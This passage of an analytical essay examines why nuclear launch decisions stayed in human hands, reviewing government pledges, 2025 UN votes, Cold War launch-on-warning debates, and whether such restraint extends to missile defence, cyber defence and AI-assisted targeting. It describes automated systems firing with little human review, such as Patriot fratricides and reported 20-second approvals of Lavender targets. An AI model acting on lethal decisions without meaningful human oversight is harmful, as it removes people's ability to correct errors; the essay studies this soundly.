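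The reasons governments gave only partly support the view that they held back on principle. China refers to ultimate responsibility in its white paper, but also writes that human control is needed "to prevent unauthorized actions", which is a worry about keeping power over the weapons. Russia has told the United Nations that the human decision-maker bears responsibility for using force. The American sentence, judging by its place in the review, was mainly about accidents. Responsibility is therefore clearer in the Chinese and Russian texts than in the American one, so concern about it is not only Western.

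North Korea is the exception. Under its nuclear law of September 2022, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. The law does not mention a machine, so it may only mean that officers have standing orders to retaliate. Still, a government committed to human judgement on principle would be very unlikely to have chosen those words. Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, is also missing from the Arms Control Association's list.

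### The decision and everything around it

These statements differ considerably in scope. Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons, which the president makes in the United States. The word "informing" adds the warning and advice that reach the president beforehand, and "executing" adds the steps that carry out the order. The next table applies three of the wordings to four possible arrangements. Its entries are interpretations based on the plain meaning of the words, because no government has published its own.

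| Arrangement | "The decision to use" (Biden and Xi) | "Informing and executing" (2022 joint paper) | "Positive human actions in execution" (section 1638) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone judges the warning, then a president decides | Permitted | Ruled out | Not covered |
| A president decides, then machines pass on the order and fire without crews | Permitted | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| A machine launches unless a leader stops it | Unclear | Ruled out | Ruled out |
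| A leader sets the rules in advance, then a machine detects the attack and launches | Unclear | Ruled out | Probably ruled out |

The unclear entries come from the word "control". A government could claim that humans control the decision if a leader can halt the machine, which is called being "on the loop", or if a leader switched on an automatic system before a war. The American phrase "in the loop" is stricter and would seem to exclude both. Even the narrow text would plainly forbid an AI system that decided by itself to start a nuclear war, but nobody has seriously proposed one.

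Russia's wording leaves the most room for automation. Human judgement could play a "decisive role" in the nuclear field as a whole even if a machine handled one particular step. Perimeter with officers in its bunker would easily fit this wording, and the version without them might too, provided that the leaders had switched it on. Russia has also objected to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because they have no clear definition in international law. This is a fair legal point, but leaving such terms out also keeps the commitment vague.

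The wording of the American promise seems to have loosened slightly. In 2022 it covered "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The 2026 version drops those words and promises a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing. This could be a shorter statement of the same policy, or it could mean that one officer at the end of a largely automated warning process is enough. The difference matters more than it did in 2022. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) reports that Admiral Correll told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to Strategic Command's mission.

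A promise of human control would not by itself have stopped Eisenhower from predelegating launch authority to generals, since they are human too. The American texts mention the president's decisions but do not say that only the president may decide. Britain's promise of "human political control" and Russia's of "strict oversight" by its highest military and political leaders come closest to protecting the leader's authority as well as human control.

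### Votes at the United Nations

In 2025 Mexico proposed a resolution on AI in nuclear command, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved it on 6 November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Klare (2025) notes in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that this was the Assembly's first attempt to address the subject. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions.

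The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes both the Biden–Xi wording and the broader French and British wording, and goes further than either. It "demands" human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to tell international forums how they put those policies into practice.

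No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, gives their reasons. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to take up the matter before the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text omitted the potential benefits of AI in nuclear command, and China gave a similar reason. Pakistan said the text left out risks outside the command system and differences in how states run their forces.

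These objections concern the resolution's scope and forum, so voting against it did not mean supporting automatic launch. But the governments that had promised human control were unwilling to let other states hold them to a broader version of it. Judging by the vote, they cared more about keeping outsiders away from their command systems than about writing the principle into an international text.

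Talks since then have produced little. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the United Nations' first meeting on military AI, a three-day "informal exchange" in Geneva in June 2026. Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, judged such exchanges inconclusive. The Non-Proliferation Treaty conference also ended without agreement that year, for the third time in a row. In October, the United States told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that the United Nations was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

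Direct talks between governments might suit the subject better. Trump said he had discussed nuclear arms control with Xi in China in 2026 and expected further meetings, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. Ahead of the two presidents' September summit in Washington, Kimball (2026) urged them in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* to open talks on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems. He wrote that the nuclear states had not yet held sustained discussions on how to put human control into practice.

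### Whether the promises cost anything

A sceptic can say that all these governments gave up something none of them wanted. McGuire's colleagues at the Pentagon were puzzled that anyone would think of using AI to make nuclear decisions, and AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to hand launch authority to machines now or later. A promise not to do something nobody wants to do is poor evidence of principle. As Shanahan points out, the 2022 joint paper does not mention AI. It describes human control as long-standing policy, so it recorded what the three governments were already doing.

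States may have no way to verify that people control another country's nuclear weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*. A rival's software is far harder to see from space than its missile silos. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 5% chance that a rival secretly wants automatic launch. A government that didn't want it would certainly pledge to keep human control, and one that did might still make that pledge 80% of the time to hide its plans. The pledge should then lower the observer's estimate only from 5% to about 4%.

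However, the pledge does somewhat restrain a government that wants to use automation to make the kind of coercive threat Schelling described. Such a threat works only if the enemy knows about the machine, so the government would have to break its word in public. The pledge does very little to restrain a government that wants a secret system as insurance against decapitation, as the Soviet Union did.

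The resistance to stronger wording also suggests that governments take the wording seriously, since they would have little reason to bargain over texts that had no effect. The State Department's draft declaration on military AI contained the 2022 commitment on informing and executing, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. China would not sign that wording at Seoul, then accepted a narrower version. However, governments mostly resisted outside scrutiny and the extension to warning and advice, and none seems to have found the ban on launch by machine hard to accept.

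Supporters can also point out that the pledges let officials who dislike a proposed system ask whether it complies with stated policy, which McGuire could not do in 2021. The commitment has also lasted. The Trump administration repeated it in May 2026, even though it was trying to speed up the military's adoption of AI and had voted against the UN resolution. Congress has put a version of it into law in Section 1638, but that section is a statement of policy, and a future Congress could repeal it. The pledges also give other governments a standard to cite if a nuclear power changes course, though this would embarrass some leaders more than others.

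They do not address the danger that worries most specialists. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* warns that stopping AI from seizing control of nuclear weapons does little to reduce the risk of unintended launches. A president might keep the final decision and still base it on a faulty assessment.

### Making human control operational

Most proposals from 2026 try to extend human control beyond the launch decision to the systems that inform it. Kimball wants nuclear states to build "firebreaks" into their command systems. These automatic barriers would block any step towards nuclear use unless a person had approved it. He would also physically separate early-warning software from launch systems and keep AI from choosing nuclear targets, either in war plans or during a conflict. Finally, he asks states to give up postures that call for prompt retaliation, which would reduce the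 time pressure that makes automation attractive.

A physical gap is a good safeguard because it would work even if the software behaved unexpectedly, and a government's own inspectors could confirm that it was there. But it would not have helped in 1979 or 1980, when the false data went to people, who could have believed it and acted on it.

Kimball also proposes that military officials report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations and that independent auditors check their practices. Under his proposal, states would report to a standing group of experts from many countries. The nuclear powers are unlikely to tell such a group much, given how they voted in 2025. National audits have a better chance, since a government could let people with security clearances inspect its systems without revealing those systems to a rival.

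Governments would need to agree on what auditors were looking for before auditors could check anything. RSIS lists the definitions of human control and oversight among the open questions. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for cooperative security agreements to turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. A useful definition might specify how long a person must have to decide, whether that person can see the sensor data without the software's interpretation, and what happens if nobody acts.

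## Which explanation fits the record

The selection argument has four steps: faster rivals gain an advantage, machines decide faster than people, rivals must therefore use machines or fall behind, and those who fall behind copy the leader or drop out. People still hold the authority to launch nuclear weapons, so at least one step must fail for these weapons, unless that authority is only formal.

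If states kept human launch authority because their forces could survive a first strike, step 1 fails, because a state that can retaliate tomorrow gains little by retaliating in ten minutes. Vulnerable states should then have been the first to adopt launch on warning or automation. Step 1 also fails if sensors are unreliable, since a fast response to a false alarm starts a war. If that is the reason, resistance to these options should fade as warning improves.

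If leaders kept human launch authority to protect their own power or out of principle, speed was still an advantage, but step 3 fails. A leader might accept being slower to avoid sharing control, or to avoid letting a machine kill millions with nobody to answer for it. We would expect a leader guarding his power to be as wary of generals as of machines, at least until an enemy threatens to kill him, and a leader acting on principle to refuse automation even where it would work and help. Someone who thinks control had already eroded can accept all four steps, and would expect presidents to keep formal authority while sensors, planners and staff determined the outcome.

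| Explanation | United States | Soviet Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivable forces | Partly fits: submarines made waiting possible, but launch on warning still entered the war plan | Fits well: planners counted on surviving silos and built Perimeter to protect the launch order | Fits poorly: a small, exposed force did without fast launch for decades |
| Unreliable sensors | Fits the lack of automation, but not the launch-on-warning option | Fits well: leaders would normally wait for explosions | Fits so far: faster launch is becoming possible as sensors arrive |
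| Leaders' power | Fits poorly: presidents gave commanders advance authority in peacetime | Mixed: separate custody of warheads, but shared launch authority | Mixed: central custody, but no known provision for the leaders' deaths |
| Principle | Little evidence before 2022 | No moral reason on record | Official statements only since 2024 |
| Control already eroded | Partly fits: little time and a prepared recommendation, but officers stopped false alarms | Partly fits: Perimeter's missiles needed no crews, but people kept the decision | Fits poorly so far |

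Unreliable sensors are the explanation that best fits the record, although the Soviet entries depend on disputed facts. *Strategic Command and Control*, a page from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the Soviet command system as built for launch on warning and says the General Staff holds the launch codes and could attack with or without political permission. Podvig disagrees on both points, and his account deserves more weight because he cites people who worked on the system.

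Even by Podvig's account, the general secretary almost certainly could not order a launch alone. A leader concerned mainly with power would hardly have accepted that limit, so shared authority makes more sense as protection against the leader. During the August 1991 coup, the arms control expert Wolfgang Panofsky told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that people usually worried about losing control of nuclear weapons from below, but the coup raised the danger of losing it at the top.

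### Whether speed ever paid

Step 4 requires that some states lose because they launch too slowly. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so no state has disappeared for that reason, and planners have had no defeated rival to learn from. The Soviet Union did disappear, but not because of its launch procedures, and Russia inherited its missiles.

Without a war, nobody can tell whether selection would favor human or automatic launch. Suppose a state with human launch authority would suffer a real attack once in 1,000 years, and an automatic system would deter half of those attacks. Automation would then prevent one war every 2,000 years. If the system launched by mistake more often than that, states that automated would be destroyed more often than states that didn't. At those rates, 80 years of rivalry would bring only about an 8% chance of an attack, so centuries might pass before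 anyone learned which design was better.

Even in a war, countries that could launch quickly might have fared no better than slower ones. In the earlier illustration, launching on warning gave the United States about 900 warheads to retaliate with instead of 475. Either number would have devastated the Soviet Union, and the extra warheads would not have saved American cities.

Planners still felt pressure because they could imagine losing. According to the National Security Archive, even Paul Nitze, who opposed launch on warning, thought in 1970 that Washington could "be forced" into it if the vulnerability of its Minuteman missiles seemed "at least theoretically possible". The alternatives he saw were a first-strike capability or a sea-based missile force. Launch on warning entered the war plan in 1979, without any evidence from war that it would help.

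Fear can also push states to adapt to a threat that does not exist. Soviet commanders noticed that American missile silos had little overhead protection and stood close together. Burr and Savranskaya report that the commanders took this as a sign that the missiles were for a first strike. American analysts, for their part, overestimated Soviet aggressiveness. A firm that misjudges its rivals loses money and may learn from it, but nuclear planners could hold a mistaken belief for decades without an event to correct it.

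The same kind of pressure could return without a war. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) warns that a state worried about its deterrent might diversify its nuclear forces or adopt launch on warning. It adds that AI-enabled conventional weapons could threaten nuclear command systems.

During the Cold War, fear led both sides to automate steps that follow the launch decision. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* reports that Strategic Air Command began using an automated network to transmit launch messages in 1968. In Russia, automation cut the time needed to retarget and launch all of the country's missiles to ten seconds once its leaders had decided. Rivalry therefore pushed both countries to automate, as step 3 predicts, but neither automated the decision itself.

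### Whether better sensors would have changed the choice

Better sensors would have resolved some of the objections American officials raised to launch on warning, but others would have applied even if every warning were true.

Lawrence Lynn, a defence analyst on Nixon's National Security Council staff, focused on unreliable warnings. In 1969 he prepared Henry Kissinger to tell newspaper columnists that firing on warning was "dangerous and irresponsible". Half of the initial reports from one type of long-range radar were false. The White House also had a political motive for this argument, because opponents of its missile defence plans had apparently suggested launch on warning as another way to save the missiles. Lynn admitted that a new satellite might give only one false alarm a year, so his objection could weaken as equipment improved. In 1970 a Pentagon advisory panel thought a president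 might not be able to be sure of an attack until warheads had exploded.

Other officials objected to haste. When Harold Brown, later Carter's defence secretary, favoured being able to launch on "unambiguous" warning, K. Wayne Smith of the National Security Council staff replied that this could encourage one side to act rashly in a crisis. The RAND analysts who studied Minuteman in 1975 wanted this capability as a deterrent, but they did not think the survival of land-based missiles was important enough to justify "such an awesome commitment". Pentagon analysts made the same kind of objection in 1978, when they wrote that a president should not have to decide in a few minutes.

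A review of nuclear targeting for the Carter administration objected to forcing a "use or lose" choice on the president "if there are other options available". Those options included submarines and bombers, so the objection depended on having forces that could survive an attack. A president with only silo missiles would have had a much weaker case for taking time to decide.

The objection to haste can also overlap with leaders' desire to keep power. Strategic Air Command planners called firing on warning "politically unacceptable" in 1968, and the National Security Archive's editors think the planners' reason was probably that it reduced the president's control. A president might want that control to prevent a mistake or simply to keep power.

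One more term in the rule worked out for Perimeter combines these reasons. As before, *q* is the chance that a warning is real and *r* the chance that waiting would make retaliation impossible. The new term, *k*, is how many times worse it is to start a war by mistake than to leave a real attack unanswered. Launching at once makes sense only if

*q* × *r* > *k* × (1 − *q*).

Poor sensors lower *q*, survivable forces lower *r*, and a greater fear of starting a war by mistake raises *k*. If *k* is 1 and a warning is only 9% likely to be real, launching makes no sense even if waiting would lose every weapon. If the warning is 99% likely to be real, launching makes sense whenever *r* is above about 1%. Bad sensors alone could therefore have held leaders back, but with very good sensors, forces would have to be almost perfectly survivable to do the same. A leader who set *k* at 100 would wait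 even if the warning was 99% likely to be real.

However, a high *k* only means that launching requires great confidence, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. A machine following a president's instructions would even spare the president a rushed decision, which is part of what Lowther and McGiffin want. The Pentagon analysts of 1978 looked instead to a well-briefed human successor.

Soviet practice gives better evidence that proof of an attack mattered more than speed. According to Podvig, the Soviet Union began a massive programme in the early 1980s to harden its missiles and command system so that it could retaliate while an attack was still under way. Missiles would be able to launch even after warheads had hit neighbouring silos, but the launch order would still depend on detecting nuclear explosions. The programme was therefore meant to speed up the response after the Soviet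 Union had proof of an attack. New Soviet satellites could confirm a warning, but they did not give leaders more time to decide.

The American war plan included launch on warning despite both objections. The Pentagon accepted it as "an interim measure" to strengthen deterrence, not as a substitute for making the missiles less vulnerable, and the launch decision stayed with the president. The argument continued even after four decades of better sensors. An analyst writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2019) warned that time pressure could lead a president to respond to a false warning or fail to respond to a real attack. The analyst proposed an option called "decide under attack", which would let the president order a delayed response.

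### Whether principle acted alone

The clearest evidence that governments kept human launch authority on principle would be a case in which one could have automated launch and would have gained from it, but refused despite having no other sufficient reason to do so.

Perimeter's rejected automatic trigger comes closest to being a feasible and useful system that was still turned down. It looks feasible because the command rocket worked in the 1984 test and the version with officers already used sensors to detect explosions. It also looks useful to leaders who feared decapitation. But Danilevich said that officials had found such systems "too dangerous and unreliable", so the people who rejected it may not have thought it could be made safe and reliable enough to use.

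The Soviets may also have thought they didn't need an automatic trigger. One Soviet document cited by Podvig suggests that the military expected only about 15% of its mobile missile launchers to survive an attack, but thought these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. And if the witnesses who said the trigger was in place were right, the Soviets may not have rejected it at all.

The United States could probably have built something similar by the late 1960s. It had a network of bomb alarms, missiles that could launch within a minute, and rockets that broadcast launch orders. The declassified papers on launch on warning record no proposal to connect them. A strong taboo may have made the idea unthinkable. But the bomb alarms also produced false alarms, submarines made automatic retaliation less necessary, and any proposal might still be secret.

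Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet prime minister until 1980, came closer to refusing on principle. According to Soviet witnesses, he "very categorically prohibited" even discussing launch on warning. The ban suggests that his objection was more than technical. However, Soviet warning systems at the time were too poor to support a quick launch, and defence leaders later gave the option more emphasis. Kosygin was also objecting to launching early, whether a person or a machine gave the order.

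Practical reasons are enough to explain each of these cases. Leaders may also have objected on principle, but a leader who already had practical reasons to refuse would never have had to rely on the moral one.

### What a surviving record can establish

Only three countries are well studied, which is too few to choose among five explanations with certainty. The countries also influenced one another, so they are not fully independent cases. The Soviet Union copied American command rockets, and China watched both superpowers insist on the value of fast launch. Even so, many people generalise from the nuclear case. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it for AI.

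The missing documents matter most where the explanations conflict. The date when American planners first believed they could launch on warning is still classified. Bruce Blair wrote a study of the subject for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, but the Pentagon classified it so highly that nobody has been able to find it. Podvig says there is almost no documentary evidence on Soviet accidents, though he is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known.

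Hines and colleagues, who interviewed Soviet officials, argued that written records rarely explain why someone made a decision. That is a good reason to collect testimony, but memories fade, and witnesses can die before others' accounts are checked with them. The researchers interviewed Marshal Akhromeev, who reportedly rejected the automatic trigger. But he died in 1991, two years before the designer Viktor Surikov told them about the rejection, so they could not ask him to confirm it.

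Survivorship makes the record look more reassuring than it should, because historians can study it only if enough people survive. If human control carried a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, the world would still have had a 46% chance of avoiding one in the 77 years since the first Soviet nuclear test. If the annual risk were 0.1%, that chance would be 93%, only about twice as high.

A disastrous experiment with automation could be missing from history for the same reason, so the lack of states with automated launch is slightly weaker evidence that governments avoid automation than it appears.

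### Evidence that could separate the explanations

A record of Akhromeev's reasons would be the most useful Soviet disclosure. If he worried about faulty sensors, that would support the view that unreliable equipment held states back. If he thought mobile missiles and submarines made the trigger unnecessary, that would strengthen the case for survivable forces as the explanation. If he argued that officers must take responsibility for the launch even when sensors are perfect, that would be much better evidence of principle than anything now available.

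On the American side, a Carter-era critique called launch on warning "dangerous, wrong, and ineffective", but censors removed most of its argument. The full text might show whether "wrong" was a moral judgement or a practical one.

Future choices could also help show which explanation is right. If China completes its warning system but still keeps warheads off its missiles in peacetime, poor sensors will no longer explain its restraint. If it changes its posture soon after the sensors become reliable, that would support the sensor explanation, unless new threats to its forces appeared at the same time.

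Weaker nuclear states would provide a harder test. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that every nuclear power would keep machines out of launch decisions, and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. If such a state automated despite poor sensors, its fear of being unable to retaliate would have outweighed its fear of error. If it gave advance authority to officers instead, its leaders would seem to trust their generals more than a machine, which would count against the explanation based on leaders' power. The best evidence for principle would be a state with vulnerable forces and excellent sensors that still refused to automate.

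Erosion would be harder to detect because no one would have to announce a change. War on the Rocks warns of "creeping automation" if states do not reach formal agreements on AI in nuclear operations. SIPRI finds broad agreement on keeping human control, but also finds that states and experts view it differently. Two governments could therefore make the same promise and leave their officers with very different powers. Exercise records could show the difference if they included how often officers rejected the software's assessment and how long they had to do so.

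## Whether nuclear restraint carries over to other decisions

The history of nuclear launch authority offers some hope to anyone who wants people to stay in charge of military AI. For decades, governments that feared annihilation, and might have had only minutes to respond, left the launch decision to a person. If rivalry that intense did not force them to automate it, then the selection argument describes a pressure that states can resist, and a general who says that competition leaves no choice but to automate may be mistaken.

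Nuclear restraint may not carry over to other decisions, because launch is one of the easiest military decisions to keep in human hands. It rarely arises, nobody can undo it, very few people make it, and a state that is sure it can retaliate gains little by retaliating sooner. AI also differs from nuclear technology. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that private companies lead AI development, that AI is digital rather than physical, and that it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate.

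The comparison is still useful despite these differences. Hatz argues that we can learn from finding out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Restraint may likewise depend on features of nuclear launch that other decisions lack, and identifying those features would also be instructive.

### A checklist

Each of the four features makes human control less of a disadvantage or more valuable. When a decision is rare, a human's slowness does little harm, and a machine has few real cases to learn from. When a mistake is irreversible, a last chance to refuse is very valuable. When only a few people decide, leaders can keep the authority to themselves and rivals know whom to call. When speed gains little, a government can wait for a person to decide.

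| Decision | Rare? | Irreversible? | Made by few people? | Little gained by speed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear retaliation | Yes | Yes, on a vast scale | Yes | Yes, if forces and commanders can survive |
| Missile defence | Attacks are rare but may come in salvos | Yes, on a small scale | No | No |
| Cyber defence | No | Usually not | No | No |
| Choosing targets in war | No | Yes, for the people hit | No | Depends on the target |
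| Warning and advice to leaders | Crises are rare, reports are daily | Not until somebody acts on it | Yes | Usually |

If the checklist is right, we would expect governments to have automated missile and cyber defence long ago and to be arguing about targets now. That is roughly what has happened, but it supports the checklist only modestly, because anyone writing it today already knows what governments automated.

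### Missile defence

The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, is a warship's last defence against missiles. Once sailors switch it to automatic, it searches, tracks and fires by itself. It is effective to about 1.5 kilometres, which a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers in five seconds, too little time for an officer to usefully approve each shot.

Larger systems give their crews more choice about how much to automate. On ships with the Aegis combat system, officers set rules in advance about which speeds, heights and directions mark an object as a threat. The computer can then recommend a shot or, in its most automatic setting, fire at whatever fits the rules unless somebody stops it. The Army's Patriot batteries have a semi-automatic mode, in which a person approves each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless a person intervenes. Eisenhower had accepted a similar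 trade of control for speed when he gave air-defence commanders advance authority to fire nuclear weapons.

Patriot batteries twice shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, one hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the Tornado's identification signal was apparently not working. British investigators found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The next day, an American F-16 pilot believed an enemy radar had locked on to him, fired at it and hit a Patriot radar, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April, a Patriot shot down an American Navy Hornet and killed its pilot.

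The two fatal shootdowns happened in different ways, according to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018). In the first, a person approved the shot at the Tornado. Before the second, the screen showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and the crew was ordered to make the launchers ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, reported in 2005 that the system operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq had made nine ballistic missile attacks. That is about 4,500 friendly flights per attack, so even a very low error rate would have produced accidents. The panel wanted operators to be more involved, but the Army kept automatic fire.

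Human approval did not save the Tornado, because the crew that approved the shot had little to go on except the computer's classification. People are also not always more reliable than the computer. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Its Aegis system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but sailors reported that it was descending towards the ship.

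A rough calculation shows why armed forces accept such risks. Suppose that waiting for approval adds ten percentage points to the chance of losing a ship with 300 people aboard. An average of 30 more people then die in each real attack. If a false shot kills two people in a friendly jet, automatic fire saves lives overall as long as there are fewer than 15 false shots for each real attack. If it kills 290 people in an airliner, the limit falls to about one false shot for every ten real attacks. A mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions, while faster retaliation would save few lives at home.

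### Cyber defence

Attacks on computer networks can spread too fast for a person to approve each response. In January 2003, the number of machines infected by the Slammer worm initially doubled about every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes it had infected most of the computers vulnerable to it. Defenders therefore let software block traffic and disconnect suspicious machines without human approval. If the software makes a mistake, someone usually loses an hour's work, and a technician can reverse the action.

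However, many small decisions can amount to a large one if the same software makes them all. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Engineers withdrew it after 78 minutes, too late for the machines that had already installed it. Anyone who applies the checklist to a single blocked computer can reach the wrong conclusion if they forget how many others run the same program.

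Disconnecting one's own laptop is also much less risky than attacking the foreign computer that seems responsible. That computer may belong to a hospital whose network someone else has hijacked, and its government may treat the counterattack as an act of war. Speed is a good reason to automate the disconnection but a much weaker reason to automate the counterattack, which can usually wait until someone has worked out who is to blame. This distinction matters more as attacks become easier to automate. Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026) lists orchestrating cyber-attacks among the tasks that armed forces are giving to AI.

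### Recommending a target and choosing one

A targeting program may recommend a target and leave the decision to an officer. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention after someone activates it. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* stresses that using AI to analyse images or navigate does not by itself make a weapon autonomous.

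As far as the public evidence shows, AI's role in the American operations against Iran in early 2026 was to recommend targets. US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* says AI-assisted systems helped achieve that pace. The Washington Post reported that American forces had used a chatbot made by Anthropic to identify about 1,000 targets, according to Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*.

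A thousand targets a day means one every 86 seconds, but officers can review targets in parallel. Seven teams working around the clock could give each target ten minutes. How much attention each target gets therefore depends partly on how many teams a commander assigns.

In Gaza, the dispute is over whether officers really reviewed the recommendations. The Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military replied that the system was only a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officers were right, they kept the authority to approve strikes but relied on the system for most of the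 decision.

The war in Ukraine provides the clearest examples of weapons that may select their own targets. Russia deployed the V2U attack drone in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and strike a target without an operator. That June, Ukrainian drones struck Russian airfields in Operation Spiderweb. Operators picked the final groups of targets, but the drones could continue after losing their radio link and pick out targets by computer vision. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes both cases.

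On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to a New York Times investigation summarised by Outlook India, people directed the drone to the station, and its software then apparently picked out the propane tanks. Homeland Security Newswire reports that the drone seems to have had no antenna for contact with an operator, and that Ukrainian commanders thought it fully autonomous. Both accounts could be true if people set the destination before launch. A Ukrainian developer claims that ten of his country's drones attacked Russian soldiers with no human in the loop, but this is harder to assess because it rests on his word.

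Jamming explains much of the attraction of autonomous drones. When an enemy cuts the radio link, an army can either let the drone finish its mission alone or lose it. Nuclear powers faced the same problem and spent billions on aircraft, buried antennas and backup rockets to keep commanders in contact with their weapons, but nobody will spend that much to keep an operator connected to a cheap drone.

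Even so, armies have not automated everything they could. Israel's Harpy drone could already find and destroy radars by itself in the early 1990s. The American defence company Anduril builds Altius drones that can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. Just Security describes such restraint as a choice, though often one that reflects the weapons' technical limits. As with nuclear launch, it is hard to tell whether the restraint comes from principle or from distrust of the equipment.

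### American policy since 2025

The latest published version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, dates from January 2023. The Department of War summarises its central rule as allowing commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is weaker than requiring a human in the loop. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and it exempts many human-supervised defensive systems, such as Phalanx, from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need. Just Security interprets it to mean that the United States does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, but notes that the department has never said so directly.

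In 2026 the policy moved towards more autonomy. The Pentagon began requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the coercive measures the Pentagon took in February and March against Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

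In April the military revised its targeting doctrine, without announcing it, to anticipate systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. The revision says that faster warfare and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", which is the selection argument. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current practice, so this does not contradict the doctrine's statement about what may be required later.

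On 5 June Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the risks a hurried update could pose to American troops and allies. The deadline passed in early September. Late that month, Segye Ilbo reported that the new version was still unpublished.

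The same order may have removed one written safeguard on nuclear weapons. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI "and associated guidance". That guidance had forbidden agencies to use AI in ways that removed the human from the loop in a president's nuclear decisions. The public text of Trump's memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, though it provides for a classified annex. His administration had repeated the promise of human control a month earlier, and Section 1638 remains in force, so any removal was probably a side effect and not a change of policy.

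On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread drones and robots through the armed forces. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). The project's leaders want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, but Congress must act before it can be fully established (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

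The best evidence for doubting that nuclear restraint carries over to other decisions comes from negotiations on conventional weapons. At United Nations talks in Geneva in September 2026, American and Russian diplomats reportedly led last-minute changes that cut a provision for people to review AI-selected targets before an attack. Segye Ilbo took this report from the Washington Post, and it relies on anonymous sources. The text under negotiation was also not binding. But both governments had promised human control of nuclear weapons in May of that year, and if the report is right, they did not think that promise should extend to other weapons.

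CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that selects targets as part of the weapon system. This would bring the software's recommendations under the rules for weapons, which are currently hard to apply to them. It would not settle how long an officer must look at a recommendation before approving it.

### Warning and advice to leaders

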